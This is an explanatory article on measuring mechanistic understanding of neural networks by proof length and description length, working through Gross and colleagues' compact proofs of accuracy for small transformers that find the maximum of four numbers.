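# Proof length and compression as measures of mechanistic understanding

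## Explanations, proofs and description length

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the thousands or billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody writes down the algorithm those numbers carry out. Researchers try to recover that algorithm by finding a mechanistic explanation, an account of it specific enough to predict the network's outputs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. They define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs,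 or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it.

That definition gives no way to measure how well someone understands a network. Two researchers may both say they understand it, and both may predict its outputs well, while one has a worked-out account of the algorithm and the other has a rough idea plus a long list of observed cases. Researchers have tried two ways to measure the difference. One is to turn the explanation into a mathematical proof about the network and count the steps needed to check it. The other is to write the explanation in a fixed language and count the bits. Both favour short accounts, but an object that is tiny by one measure can be enormous by the other.

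### A small network

Most of the networks in this line of research are transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens are words, pieces of words or, in small experiments, numbers. The transformer converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and its layers add to these vectors. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it divides 100% among the tokens so far and adds in an average of what those positions hold, weighted by these shares. A ReLU layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by some weights, replaces every negative result with zero, and multiplies by more weights. At the end, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is its answer.

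Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained very small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head, no ReLU layer and 8,320 weights. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all.

### Faithfulness and compression

An explanation of even this network has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes and not just what a person would have done in its place. It also has to be shorter than the network's 8,320 weights, which are perfectly faithful but don't explain the network.

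Researchers usually test an explanation's faithfulness by ablation, which means disabling part of the network and measuring the effect on its performance. If a part is unimportant according to the explanation, disabling it should do little harm. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resampling ablation replaces it with the part's output on another, randomly chosen input. *Causal Scrubbing*, a method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, favours resampling because zeros and averages can push a network into states it never reaches in normal use.

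Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give a typical scoring rule. They look for a circuit, a small subset of the network's parts that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. Write m(C) for performance when everything outside the circuit C is mean-ablated, m(M) for the performance of the whole model, and m(∅) for performance with every part ablated. Then

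faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A second score, completeness, uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0.

Taking the entire network as the circuit explains nothing, yet it gets a perfect score on both faithfulness and completeness. The numerator and denominator of the faithfulness fraction are equal, so faithfulness is 1. Ablating the circuit ablates everything, so completeness is 0.

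Interpretability researchers report the size of a circuit next to its scores. Arora and colleagues reach near-perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons of an eight-billion-parameter language model. Some researchers also test for minimality, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes as checking, often by random ablation, that every component in the circuit is necessary. Neither practice really measures how compressed the explanation is. An entire network would pass the minimality test if it had no idle parts, and a list of 200 neurons shows where a computation happens but not what it is.

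Ablation scores can fall as a hypothesis becomes more detailed. Redwood Research tested three claims about a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The first claim named the attention heads that matter, and the other two described how those heads get their information. The score was the share of the network's performance that remained after the researchers swapped all the activations that the claims implied were interchangeable. The first claim scored 88% when combined with the second and 84% when combined with the third. All three together scored only 72%, because each added detail allows more swaps and gives the hypothesis more chances to be wrong. Results also depend on how strict the ablation is. The circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) hold up under mean ablation but are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing.

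### Running a program as a proof

A proof can supply the missing measure of length, and a computation can be part of a proof. For example, one can prove that there are 168 primes below 1,000 by arguing that a certain procedure always counts primes correctly, then running the procedure and recording every step. The argument and the record together are a proof, and a sceptic can check both.

Gross and colleagues build their proofs from a program, C, and a mathematical argument, Q. C takes a network's weights and returns a number. Q shows that, for any network of the given architecture, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. They run C on one particular network and record the steps of the run, called a trace. If C returns 0.95, Q and the trace together prove that this network is right on at least 95% of inputs. Q is fixed and is short even compared with the list of weights,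 so nearly all of the proof's length is in the trace and can be measured by counting the steps in the run.

The steps are floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications of the kind of decimal number that computers use. Gross and colleagues count only the operations needed to check a proof, so if it uses a particular factorisation of a matrix, they count the work of verifying the factors but not the work of finding them. They allow any formal proof system in which checking time grows in proportion to the proof's length. Because computers round numbers, a fully rigorous version would also need a proof that the rounding errors are harmless, which they do not provide.

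Two proofs need no understanding of the network. The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16,777,216 inputs and computes the fraction it answers correctly. Its Q is one line long, because the program's output is the accuracy by definition. The result is exact, averaging 99.92% over the 151 networks in the experiment, but takes about 2^47 operations, or 141 trillion. The trivial proof establishes only that accuracy is at least 0%. It requires no computation or knowledge of the weights, and it holds for every network. A bound that gives no information about the network is called vacuous. Bound tightness is the accuracy that a proof guarantees divided by the network's true accuracy. It is 1 for brute force and 0 for the trivial proof.

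A proof can also fall between the trivial proof and the brute-force one without reflecting any understanding of the network. Running the network on half of the inputs and assuming that it fails on the rest gives a guarantee of about 50% with half the computation of brute force. The conference slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) show such proofs as a straight line joining the two. An explanation adds something only if it improves on that line, with a tighter guarantee for the same number of steps or the same guarantee in fewer steps.

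Why should understanding help? Go back to the two researchers, and suppose that one of them can show from the weights that the network ignores the order of its four inputs. Then 3, 9, 9, 41 and 41, 9, 3, 9 are the same case, and a single check covers both. There are 766,480 ways to choose four numbers from 64 when order is ignored, so the proof needs about one twenty-second as many runs. The other researcher, who has no such fact to use, has to check them all. (Sampling a few thousand inputs would estimate the accuracy much more cheaply, but it puts no limit on what happens on the inputs left out, and a proof has to cover those too.)

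Real explanations are rarely exact. An explanation may ignore order when order matters a little, and the proof then has to allow for the largest error this could cause. Gross and colleagues describe the procedure as a pessimal ablation, in which the unexplained parts of the network take whatever values hurt its performance most, rather than zeros, averages or random samples. If the answer is still right under those values, it is guaranteed to be right. An unfaithful explanation therefore gives a loose bound and a shallow one gives a long proof, so a single proof tests both faithfulness and depth. In the experiments on these networks, shorter proofs did seem to require more understanding.

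A raw count of operations applies only to one network of one size. To describe how the count grows with size, computer scientists use O-notation, which keeps the fastest-growing part of a formula and drops constant factors. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way requires n multiplications for each of n² entries, so it takes O(n³) operations. Going from n = 100 to n = 200 raises the number of multiplications from one million to eight million. The brute-force proof takes O(v^(k+1)·k·d) operations, where v is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, k the number of input positions and d the length of the vector at each position. The proof runs the network on all v^k inputs, and each run takes O(v·k·d) operations.

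The work required by brute force grows exponentially with input length, and each extra position multiplies it by more than 64. Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force takes 2^54 operations for five numbers, 2^86 for ten and 2^148 for twenty. The last figure is about 2^70 times what it took to train the language model GPT-3. A proof whose operation count grows only as some fixed power of v and k avoids this exponential growth, which is why they report a proof's growth rate alongside its operation count.

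### Description length

The second measure comes from information theory and uses the idea that data with a pattern can be written in fewer symbols. For example, the instruction "print '01' 500 times" produces a string of 1,000 alternating bits, but is only 20 characters long, or 160 bits at eight bits a character. For 1,000 bits from tosses of a fair coin, the shortest description is almost certainly a copy of the bits with a short instruction to print them.

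The "almost certainly" comes from a counting argument in Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits. To save more than 20 bits, a string needs a description of at most 979 bits, and there are fewer than 2^980 such descriptions. So fewer than one string in 2^20, about a million, can be shortened by that much. This holds for any language, as long as it is fixed before anyone sees the string. Someone who chooses the code afterwards can let the single symbol "1" stand for the coin tosses and claim to have compressed 1,000 bits to one.

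The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. It depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for a string differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. This constant hardly matters for long strings but can dominate for short ones. A more serious problem is that no program can find the shortest program for every string, so Kolmogorov complexity serves as a theoretical ideal. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, a 2026 result on explanations that have to run without the original model, uses it as a lower bound.

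Practical work uses a more limited language in which lengths are computable, and it usually splits the description in two. In the simplest form of the minimum description length principle, the best hypothesis H for some data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the rule and L(D|H) the number needed to state the data once the rule is known. The second term pays for whatever the rule gets wrong.

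Suppose ten bits of the alternating string have flipped. We can still describe the string by stating the rule and then listing the exceptions. Ten bits are enough for the number of exceptions, and each exception's position takes another ten, since 2^10 is 1,024.

| String of 1,000 bits | Description | Bits for the rule | Bits for what the rule misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | Rule, no exceptions | 160 | 10 | 170 |
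| Alternating, ten bits flipped | Rule and ten exceptions | 160 | 110 | 270 |
| Coin tosses | Rule and about 500 exceptions | 160 | about 5,010 | about 5,170 |
| Coin tosses | Copied out | almost none | 1,000 | about 1,000 |

Stating the rule shortens the total description of the damaged string but lengthens that of the coin tosses. The score also penalizes overly elaborate rules. A rule that spelled out all 1,000 bits would need no corrections, but it would itself be 1,000 bits long.

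Many patterns are only tendencies, so a rule for them assigns probabilities to outcomes. An outcome with probability p takes log2(1/p) bits to encode, so likely outcomes take fewer bits than surprising ones. If a rule gives each bit a one-fifth probability of being 1, every 1 takes about 2.3 bits and every 0 about 0.3. A string of 1,000 bits with 200 ones then takes about 722 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the rule.

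When the data are a network's outputs or weights and the hypothesis is an account of how the network works, the two-part total becomes a score for the explanation. A long-winded account increases the first term, and an unfaithful one increases the second. The score's weakness is that it depends on the language chosen for L(H), since the same rule can be long in one code and short in another. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) gives one theoretical answer, universal two-part codes, whose best total on any dataset exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant. The constant does not depend on the data, but for a short dataset it may be most of the score.

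### Steps and bits

The brute-force proof shows how far apart the two measures can be. Written down, it is a program of a few lines plus the network's weights, and 8,320 weights at 32 bits each come to 266,240 bits, the size of a small image file. Checking it takes 141 trillion operations. The trace of those operations would be a gigantic document if anyone printed it, but a very compressible one, since the program and the weights are enough to regenerate it. Proof length measures the document at full size. Kolmogorov complexity measures only what it takes to regenerate it, and ignores how long that takes. (The computer scientist Charles Bennett gave the missing quantity, the running time of a nearly shortest program, a name of its own: logical depth.)

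A lookup table, by contrast, takes about 100 million bits to list the network's six-bit answer to each of the 16,777,216 inputs. That is nearly 400 times as many bits as the weights take, but finding any one answer requires only a single lookup.

So progress on one measure need not carry over to the other. A researcher who wrote the same network in 10,000 bits would have compressed it more than twenty-five-fold, but might still have to run it on all 16,777,216 inputs to prove its accuracy.

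## The Max-of-K transformer: from checking every input to shorter proofs

A proof about the largest-of-four network gets shorter when one calculation covers many inputs, and finding such calculations requires knowing how the network works. Gross and colleagues call the task Max-of-K, where K is the number of inputs. They chose K = 4 because it was the largest K for which they could run the brute-force proof. They worked out the algorithm of one trained network, checked it against summary statistics from all 151 trained networks, and then wrote proofs that increasingly rely on that algorithm.

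Each network was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. The networks still answer almost every input correctly, so they must have learned something more general than a list of cases.

### How the network finds the largest number

The 8,320 weights form seven matrices. E holds a vector of 32 numbers for each of the 64 tokens, and P holds one for each of the four positions. Four 32-by-32 matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, make up the attention head, and U converts a vector of 32 numbers into 64 logits. The network gives its answer at the last position, which Gross and colleagues call the query position. They call the token there the query token.

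An input passes through the network in four steps:

1. The network adds token and position vectors, so token t at position i becomes E_t + P_i.
2. It computes an attention score for each position, (E_q + P_last) W_Q W_Kᵀ (E_t + P_i)ᵀ / √32, where q is the query token.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the shares add up to 1.
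4. The network averages the four vectors using these shares and multiplies the average by W_V W_O. It then adds the query position's own vector and multiplies the result by U to get the logits.

Apart from softmax, the network only adds and multiplies, so one can multiply out most of the matrices in advance. The network then separates into three parts. The QK circuit determines how much attention each token gets. The OV circuit determines what each attended token adds to the logits. The direct path carries the query token's vector to the logits, bypassing the attention head. Gross and colleagues also separate the effects of tokens from those of positions, which gives five tables of numbers.

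| Table | Size | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|
| EQKE | 64 × 64 | The score a query token gives to another token |
| EQKP | 64 × 4 | The adjustment to that score for position |
| EVOU | 64 × 64 | What an attended token adds to each logit |
| PVOU | 4 × 64 | What an attended position adds to each logit |
| EU | 64 × 64 | What the query token adds to each logit directly |

EQKE is nearly a rank-one matrix, which is a matrix where each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. This means 128 numbers are enough to approximate all 4,096 entries. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of size. For EQKE, the largest piece averages about 7,800 in size across the 151 networks, and the next largest about 13. In the largest piece, the row numbers are nearly all the same, so the query token has little effect. The column numbers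 rise steadily with the size of the token receiving attention.

Each increase of 1 in a token's value raises its attention score by about 1.24. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, so a token gets about 3.44 times as much attention as the token one below it. On the input 38, 39, 40, 41, this gives 41 about 71% of the attention, 40 about 21%, 39 about 6% and 38 about 2%. When the numbers are further apart, the largest gets nearly all the attention.

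The EVOU matrix copies the attended token by raising its logit. Each diagonal entry is how much attending to a token adds to that token's own logit, and these entries are on average about 22 higher than the others. For tokens below about 7, the diagonal entry is not always the largest in its row, so copying can fail. But only 7⁴ = 2,401 of the 16,777,216 inputs consist entirely of tokens from 0 to 6.

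The other three tables matter very little. The entries of EQKP average about 0.3, and setting them all to zero raises average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. PVOU is also negligible, and the entries of EU average about 2.5 in size. So the model attends exponentially more to larger tokens and copies what it attends to.

### A bound that holds for any weights

The evidence for this account is the usual plots, averages and ablations, which don't rule out a large number of inputs on which the network does something else. The guarantee comes from Q, the argument that the program C never returns more than a network's true accuracy. Q has to hold for every network of this architecture, including untrained ones and ones that compute the maximum in some other way or not at all, so it can't assume that larger tokens get more attention. Instead, C measures how far this holds from the weights. On a network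 that attends more to smaller tokens, C returns a low number. This is still a correct lower bound, though a mistaken interpretation can make the bound too low to be useful.

The method in *Compact proofs* can use other scores in place of accuracy, and other input distributions, with only small changes to C. Writing Q is harder. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a later attempt to automate such proofs, says the key bottleneck was that someone had to write a proof by hand for each model and task. Max-of-K takes a little less work because a single Q serves all 151 networks, but a new task or architecture needs a new argument.

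C can avoid running every input because it doesn't need the exact logits. The network is right on an input if every wrong logit is lower than the right one, so C computes an upper bound on the wrong logit minus the right logit. If this bound is negative for every wrong answer, the network is right on every input the bound covers. The direct path and the attention head add their contributions to the logits, so C can bound each contribution separately and add the bounds.

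Pessimal ablation replaces a quantity that is hard to track with its worst case. Exactly tracking PVOU, the small contribution from positions, would require knowing how much attention each position gets on each input. C instead finds the position that most favours a given wrong answer and assumes, for PVOU only, that all the attention goes there. It still uses realistic attention shares for the tokens. There may be no actual input that behaves this way. Gross and colleagues call this imaginary case a relaxed input. The network does at least as well on every real input that the relaxed input stands for, so if the network passes on the relaxed input, it passes on all of them.

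An estimate can fill the same gap with a typical value. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, used nearly the same tables to estimate the average probability that a ten-input version of the network gives to the right answer, treating quantities as independent where their relationship was unknown. For a well-trained network, the estimate was 0.99992 and the measured value was 0.99990. Wu then made 100 worse networks by adding random noise to the weights. The estimates for these were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, whereas a proven lower bound can't be too high.

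Worst-case assumptions have to be used sparingly, though. The simplest bound on an attention head assumes that all its attention goes to the most harmful token in the input. This bound is sound, but it proves only that accuracy is at least 0%, since a head that ignores the maximum can't copy it. A useful C has to compute the attention shares from the weights and use worst-case assumptions only for things that hardly matter.

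### Checking every input

The brute-force proof involves no pessimism. The slides for Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024) give its C as a five-line function and leave the proof that this gives a valid bound as an exercise. The function doesn't refer to attention or to any of the five tables, so the same code would work for any network that takes these inputs.

### The cubic proof

The input (3, 9, 41, 20) has maximum 41 and query token 20. The cubic proof checks (3, 3, 41, 20) and (9, 9, 41, 20) instead of this input. If the network is right on both, it must also be right on (3, 9, 41, 20).

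This is because attention takes a weighted average. Each token has a weight, e to the power of its attention score. For any given wrong answer, each token also has a push, the amount that copying it raises the wrong logit relative to the right one. The head's total effect is the sum of weight times push, divided by the sum of the weights, and a negative result favours the right answer.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that tokens 41 and 20 together add −40 to the top of this fraction and 2 to the bottom. Token 3 has a weight of 0.1 and a push of 40, and token 9 has a weight of 0.3 and a push of 10.

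| Input | Top | Bottom | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 41, 20 | −40 + 4 + 4 = −32 | 2.2 | −14.5 |
| 9, 9, 41, 20 | −40 + 3 + 3 = −34 | 2.6 | −13.1 |
| 3, 9, 41, 20 | −40 + 4 + 3 = −33 | 2.4 | −13.75 |

The numerator and denominator of the mixed fraction are the averages of the other two fractions' numerators and denominators. Such a fraction always lies between the other two, so the mixed input can't be worse than both of the others. Position effects turn the plain averages into weighted ones, which doesn't change the conclusion. The direct path depends only on the query token and is the same for all three inputs. Gross and colleagues call this property convexity and use it to replace mixed inputs with pure sequences, which contain at most three distinct tokens: the maximum, the query token and one other.

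The proof must also account for token order, because the position scores in EQKP differ slightly. The query token is always last, but the others can appear in any order. Gross and colleagues prove that the worst order always keeps copies of the same token together once the positions are ranked by how much attention they attract. The proof therefore only has to check two arrangements, one with the third token in the most favoured positions and one with it in the least favoured. This saves almost nothing with four inputs, but with twenty, the first nineteen positions might hold nine copies of one token and ten of another, which can be arranged in 92,378 ways.

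Each remaining case consists of a maximum, a query token, a third token and the number of copies of the third token. For sequences of four tokens, the loops in C go through 178,816 such cases, about one for every 94 possible sequences. Each case also takes much less computation than a run of the network, because C computes the five tables once and then looks up most of the values, leaving little more than a softmax over k numbers. The total work grows as O(v³k²), where v is the vocabulary size and k the sequence length, whereas the brute-force proof has k in the exponent.

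C turns the cases into an accuracy by counting the inputs that each group of passed cases covers. Suppose that the maximum is 41, the query token is 20 and two of the other three tokens are smaller than 41. The maximum can be in any of three positions, and there are 41² choices for the two smaller tokens, which makes 3 × 41² = 5,043 inputs. C checks 41 cases, one for each value from 0 to 40 that a smaller token can take. If all of them pass, C counts all 5,043 inputs. If the cases for 39 and 40 fail, C counts only the 3 × 39² = 4,563 inputs that contain neither token.

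These savings depend on both the model's architecture and what it learned in training. The proof is valid because the model has one attention layer and the contributions to the logits add up, which is true even before training. The bound is good because the trained model attends to the maximum and almost completely ignores position. The Topos Institute slides summarise the insight behind the cubic proof as there being a single token that deserves attention. Although this is a fairly thin piece of understanding, it cuts the estimated work from 2^47 operations to 2^25. The proof does not depend on attention growing exponentially with token size.

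### Lumping small tokens together

To go below cubic growth, C has to work with pairs of tokens, of which there are only 64² = 4,096, instead of looping over all 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three. The third token's identity is the natural thing to drop, because the network puts so little attention on tokens well below the maximum.

In the network they studied most closely, Gross and colleagues measured how far below the maximum a token must be for its effect on the output to be small. Attending to the maximum usually puts the right logit at least 7 above the others, but attending to another token can put a wrong logit about 43 above the right one. A token one below the maximum gets about a third as much attention as the maximum, which reduces the 43 to about 13, still more than enough to overturn an advantage of 7. The harm falls to 1.1 for a token three below the maximum and 0.3 for one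 four below, so at that distance it makes little difference which token it is.

So C uses a gap, g. Suppose that g is 3, the maximum is 41 and the query token is 20, with two smaller tokens elsewhere as before. One check now covers every choice of those two tokens from 0 to 38. It assumes the highest attention score and the most harmful effect on the logits that any of these tokens has, even if the two come from different tokens. The check covers 4,563 inputs, for which the cubic proof needed 39 cases. If it fails, C counts the whole group as wrong. C also counts the inputs that contain a 39 or a 40 as wrong, without checking them.

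The best gap varies with the maximum, the query token and the number of smaller tokens, so the proof includes a table of gaps, most of them between 1 and 5. In the network examined most closely, using these gaps excludes about 6.9% of inputs. Finding the table by the obvious method takes longer than running the brute-force proof, but only storing and checking the table count towards proof length.

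*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs in general as a verifier program V(θ, E) that takes the weights θ and an explanation E. The gap table fits the role of E well. Q covers every possible table, so a badly chosen gap can only lower the bound. But a computer search produces the table, and a person could use it without knowing why the gaps are small. The table adds understanding only in the sense that no table with small gaps would pass if attention didn't fall off so quickly.

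With the third token gone, at most 6,301 cases are left, compared with 178,816 in the cubic proof.

### Separating the paths

Reducing the number of cases isn't enough if each case still takes 64 steps, as it does when the proof compares all the possible wrong answers. For example, the direct path's effect depends on the query token, and the effect of the OV circuit's copying depends on the maximum. Adding the two effects for every combination of maximum, query token and possible answer takes 64³ = 262,144 additions.

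C avoids this by first finding, for each answer, the query token whose direct path contributes most to that answer's logit. This takes one pass through the 4,096 entries of EU. C then adds this worst case to the contribution of each possible maximum, which takes another 4,096 steps. The resulting bound holds for every query token, and it isn't very loose because the entries of EU are small and depend little on the query token. If the direct path had been as strong as the OV circuit, the bound would have been too loose to be useful.

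Bounding quantities separately can give a very loose bound when they vary together. Suppose that f depends on x and y, that g depends on y and z, and that we want to find the lowest possible value of f + g without trying every combination of x, y and z. Let y have two possible values, with f equal to 10 for one and 0 for the other. Let g be −10 where f is 10 and 0 where f is 0, plus or minus 0.1 depending on z.

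| | First value of y | Second value of y |
|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 0 |
| g | −10.1 or −9.9 | −0.1 or 0.1 |
| Average of g over z | −10 | 0 |
| f plus the average of g | 0 | 0 |
| g minus its average | −0.1 or 0.1 | −0.1 or 0.1 |

The true minimum of f + g is −0.1. Taking the minimum of each separately gives 0 + (−10.1) = −10.1, which combines the f from one value of y with the g from the other. Gross and colleagues avoid this with what they call the mean+diff trick. They average g over z, add the average to f, and take the minimum of that sum, which is 0. Then they take the minimum of what is left of g, which is −0.1. The total is −0.1, exactly right in this case. In symbols, with ḡ(y) for the average of g over z,

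min (f + g) ≥ min (f + ḡ) + min (g − ḡ).

Each minimum on the right involves at most two variables. The inequality holds for any f and g, but it only helps if g varies a lot with y and little with z. Otherwise, the result can be worse than the naive bound.

In the sub-cubic proofs, the share of attention going to the maximum hardly depends on the query token. C averages this share over query tokens, combines the average with the other paths, and applies the worst case only to the deviations. Without this step, the accuracy that the basic sub-cubic proof guarantees is roughly halved. The earlier split between token tables and position tables uses the same idea. Gross and colleagues put the average position vector into the token tables, so EQKP and PVOU hold only the deviations from it.

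### Avoiding the large multiplications

The basic sub-cubic proof takes O(v²k² + v²d) operations, where d is the width of the network. The first term comes from the softmax in each case, and the second from computing the 64-by-64 tables, each of which requires about v²d = 131,072 multiplications. To reduce the second term, C has to work without some of the tables.

EQKE is the obvious candidate because it is close to rank one. C can handle the large rank-one piece exactly, with little computation, and bound the rest. Because EQKE is a product of narrow matrices, C can work with those directly instead of the full matrix, where an SVD would normally start. Verifying the decomposition this way takes O(vd²) operations.

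Putting a limit on the remainder requires another device, the max row-diff trick. Softmax gives the same shares if every score goes up by the same amount, so only differences between scores in the same row matter. The same is true of logits. Suppose that a row of a table is the product of a vector a and a matrix B. Then the largest difference between any two entries of the row is at most

the sum over k of |a_k| × (largest minus smallest entry in row k of B).

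If a = (2, −1) and the rows of B are (3, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 5), the product aB is (1, −2, −5), and the largest difference between its entries is 6. The largest differences within the rows of B are 3 and 1, so the limit is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. This is slightly too high because the limit uses the worst pair of columns for each row of B separately. But C finds the differences in B only once and uses them for every row of the table, so the direct path takes 4,096 multiplications and comparisons instead of 131,072 multiplications.

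EQKE is a product of several matrices, so C can either multiply some of them together before using the trick or apply it repeatedly along the whole chain. Applying it repeatedly takes less computation, but each step adds slack. The table gives the fastest-growing term for each option and its value when v is 64 and d is 32.

| Part of the network | Full multiplication | Partial multiplication | No large products |
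|---|---|---|---|
| QK circuit | v²d = 131,072 | vd² = 65,536 | vd = 2,048 |
| Direct path | v²d = 131,072 | – | vd = 2,048 |
| OV circuit | v²d = 131,072 | – | – |

These savings are mostly asymptotic. In a network this small, constant factors cancel much of the gain, and every sub-cubic proof is estimated to take between about 2^21 and 2^22 operations. The difference would be easier to see with a larger vocabulary and the same width.

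Gross and colleagues tried every combination of ten ways of handling the remainder of EQKE and five ways of handling the direct path, with and without the mean+diff trick. This gave 100 sub-cubic proofs, or 102 proofs including brute force and the cubic one. Gross and colleagues remark that before the low-rank step, the insights they used were mostly of the form "the model varies more along this axis than this other axis". The proof needed something like an account of how the network attends to the maximum only when they had to do without the full EQKE table. Even then, it needed only part of that account. C uses the fact that EQKE is nearly rank one, but the decomposition step doesn't use the steady rise in the column numbers, which is the first thing a person would notice in a plot.

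The last row of the table lists no faster option for EVOU, so all of Gross and colleagues' sub-cubic proofs still multiply it out in full. To copy tokens, a matrix needs the largest entry of each row to be in a different column. A rank-one matrix can't do this, because its rows are all multiples of the same list of numbers and their largest entries can fall in only one or two columns. EVOU meets this requirement for nearly all of its 64 rows, even though everything passes through vectors of only 32 numbers. Gross and colleagues think they failed to shorten this part of the proof partly because they don't understand how the network does that.

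## The Max-of-K transformer: what proof length measured

Gross and colleagues ran each of their 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 networks, which differ only in their random seeds. This produced 15,402 proofs. For each proof, they recorded the number of operations, the accuracy it guarantees and a measure of how much of the network's behaviour it leaves unexplained.

The table shows averages for nine of the strategies, where v is the vocabulary size, k the number of inputs and d the width of the network. The low-rank proofs avoid some of the large multiplications, and the quadratic proofs use none to bound the QK circuit's remainder.

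| Proof | Growth in operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1)·k·d | 99.92% | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | v³k² | 95.31% | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 70.2% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 34.9% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank QK | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 67.5% | 2^22 | 2^12 |
| Low-rank direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 63.3% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
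| Low-rank QK and direct path | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 61.0% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Quadratic QK | v²k² + vd + v²d | 31.6% | 2^21 | 2^12 |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 28.3% | 2^21 | 2^13 |

The last two columns give the nearest power of two. The guarantees differ little from network to network, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points for the cubic proof and 3.3 for the basic sub-cubic one. (These are the final figures. Gross and colleagues revised the work thirteen times between June and December 2024, and accounts of the early versions give higher guarantees for most of these proofs.)

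### Comparison with a proof that uses no understanding

Brute force takes 2^47 operations to run the network on all 2^24 inputs, or 2^23 per run, so the cubic proof takes as much computation as four runs. Without any understanding of the network, four runs would prove only that it is right on four of the 16,777,216 inputs, while the cubic proof guarantees that it is right on at least 95.31% of them.

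The brute-force estimate looks too high, though. Each of the 8,320 weights is used in at most one multiplication and one addition at each of the four positions, which comes to about 2^16 operations per run and 2^40 for all inputs. The cubic proof then takes as many operations as 512 runs. Checking 512 inputs one by one would prove an accuracy of only 0.003%, so the proof is still far more efficient than brute force.

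How enormous it looks depends on the scale of the graph's length axis. In *40*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) discussed this with Jason Gross, the lead author, and suggested plotting guaranteed accuracy against proof length. A straight line on the plot represents proofs without understanding, and the measure is how much of the area above that line the better proofs fill. With a linear length axis, the proofs in the table fill about 91% of the area, because the cubic proof guarantees most of the maximum accuracy at a tiny fraction of the maximum length. The published plots use a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width. If that axis starts at a single operation, the proofs fill only about half of the area, since none of them takes fewer than about 2^21 operations.

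Gross pointed out that some of the unfilled area may be impossible for any proof to fill. A fairer comparison would be with the best possible proof at each length, but nobody knows what that is. He thought the Max-of-K proofs do "a somewhat decent job" and fall short mainly at the shortest lengths. He was harsher about mechanistic interpretability in general, saying that by this standard it improves only slightly on brute force when proofs are long and on vacuous bounds when they are short.

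### Unexplained dimensionality

Checking whether shorter proofs contain more understanding requires a measure of understanding other than length. Gross and colleagues use "unexplained dimensionality", the number of free quantities in a proof that are left to check by enumeration after its explanation has been applied.

The measure divides a proof's treatment of the network into parts that the explanation covers and parts that it treats as black boxes. A black box could compute anything, so describing it takes a complete table of its outputs. The measure counts the numbers in that table. For example, a black box with 64 possible inputs that returns two numbers for each counts as 128 dimensions. The total for a proof is the sum over all its black boxes.

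The brute-force proof treats the network as a black box. There are 64^4 = 2^24 inputs, and the network returns 64 = 2^6 logits for each, so the proof leaves 2^24 × 2^6 = 2^30 dimensions unexplained, a little over a billion. The cubic proof uses the way the network's five tables combine, but leaves their entries unexplained. Three of the tables have 4,096 entries and two have 256, which makes 12,800 in total, roughly the reported 2^14.

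These numbers measure what a proof has to look up, however compactly it could be stored, which makes them different from description lengths. A computer can regenerate all billion logits from the 8,320 weights, so the logits have a short description, but that does not lower the brute-force proof's number. Even the cubic proof's 12,800 dimensions outnumber the weights.

### Does understanding shorten proofs?

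Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions take fewer operations. Gross and colleagues call this correlation "suggestive", and there are good reasons not to claim more.

The two counts agree partly because of how they are defined. The brute-force proof's operation count is the number of inputs times the number of operations in a run, and its dimension count is the number of inputs times 64. Any fact that lets a proof skip inputs will lower both. Lawrence Chan, a coauthor, developed the dimension count to clarify the paper's main point, so it isn't an independent check. For an independent test, researchers could give people the explanation behind each proof and measure how well they predict the network's outputs after its weights are changed.

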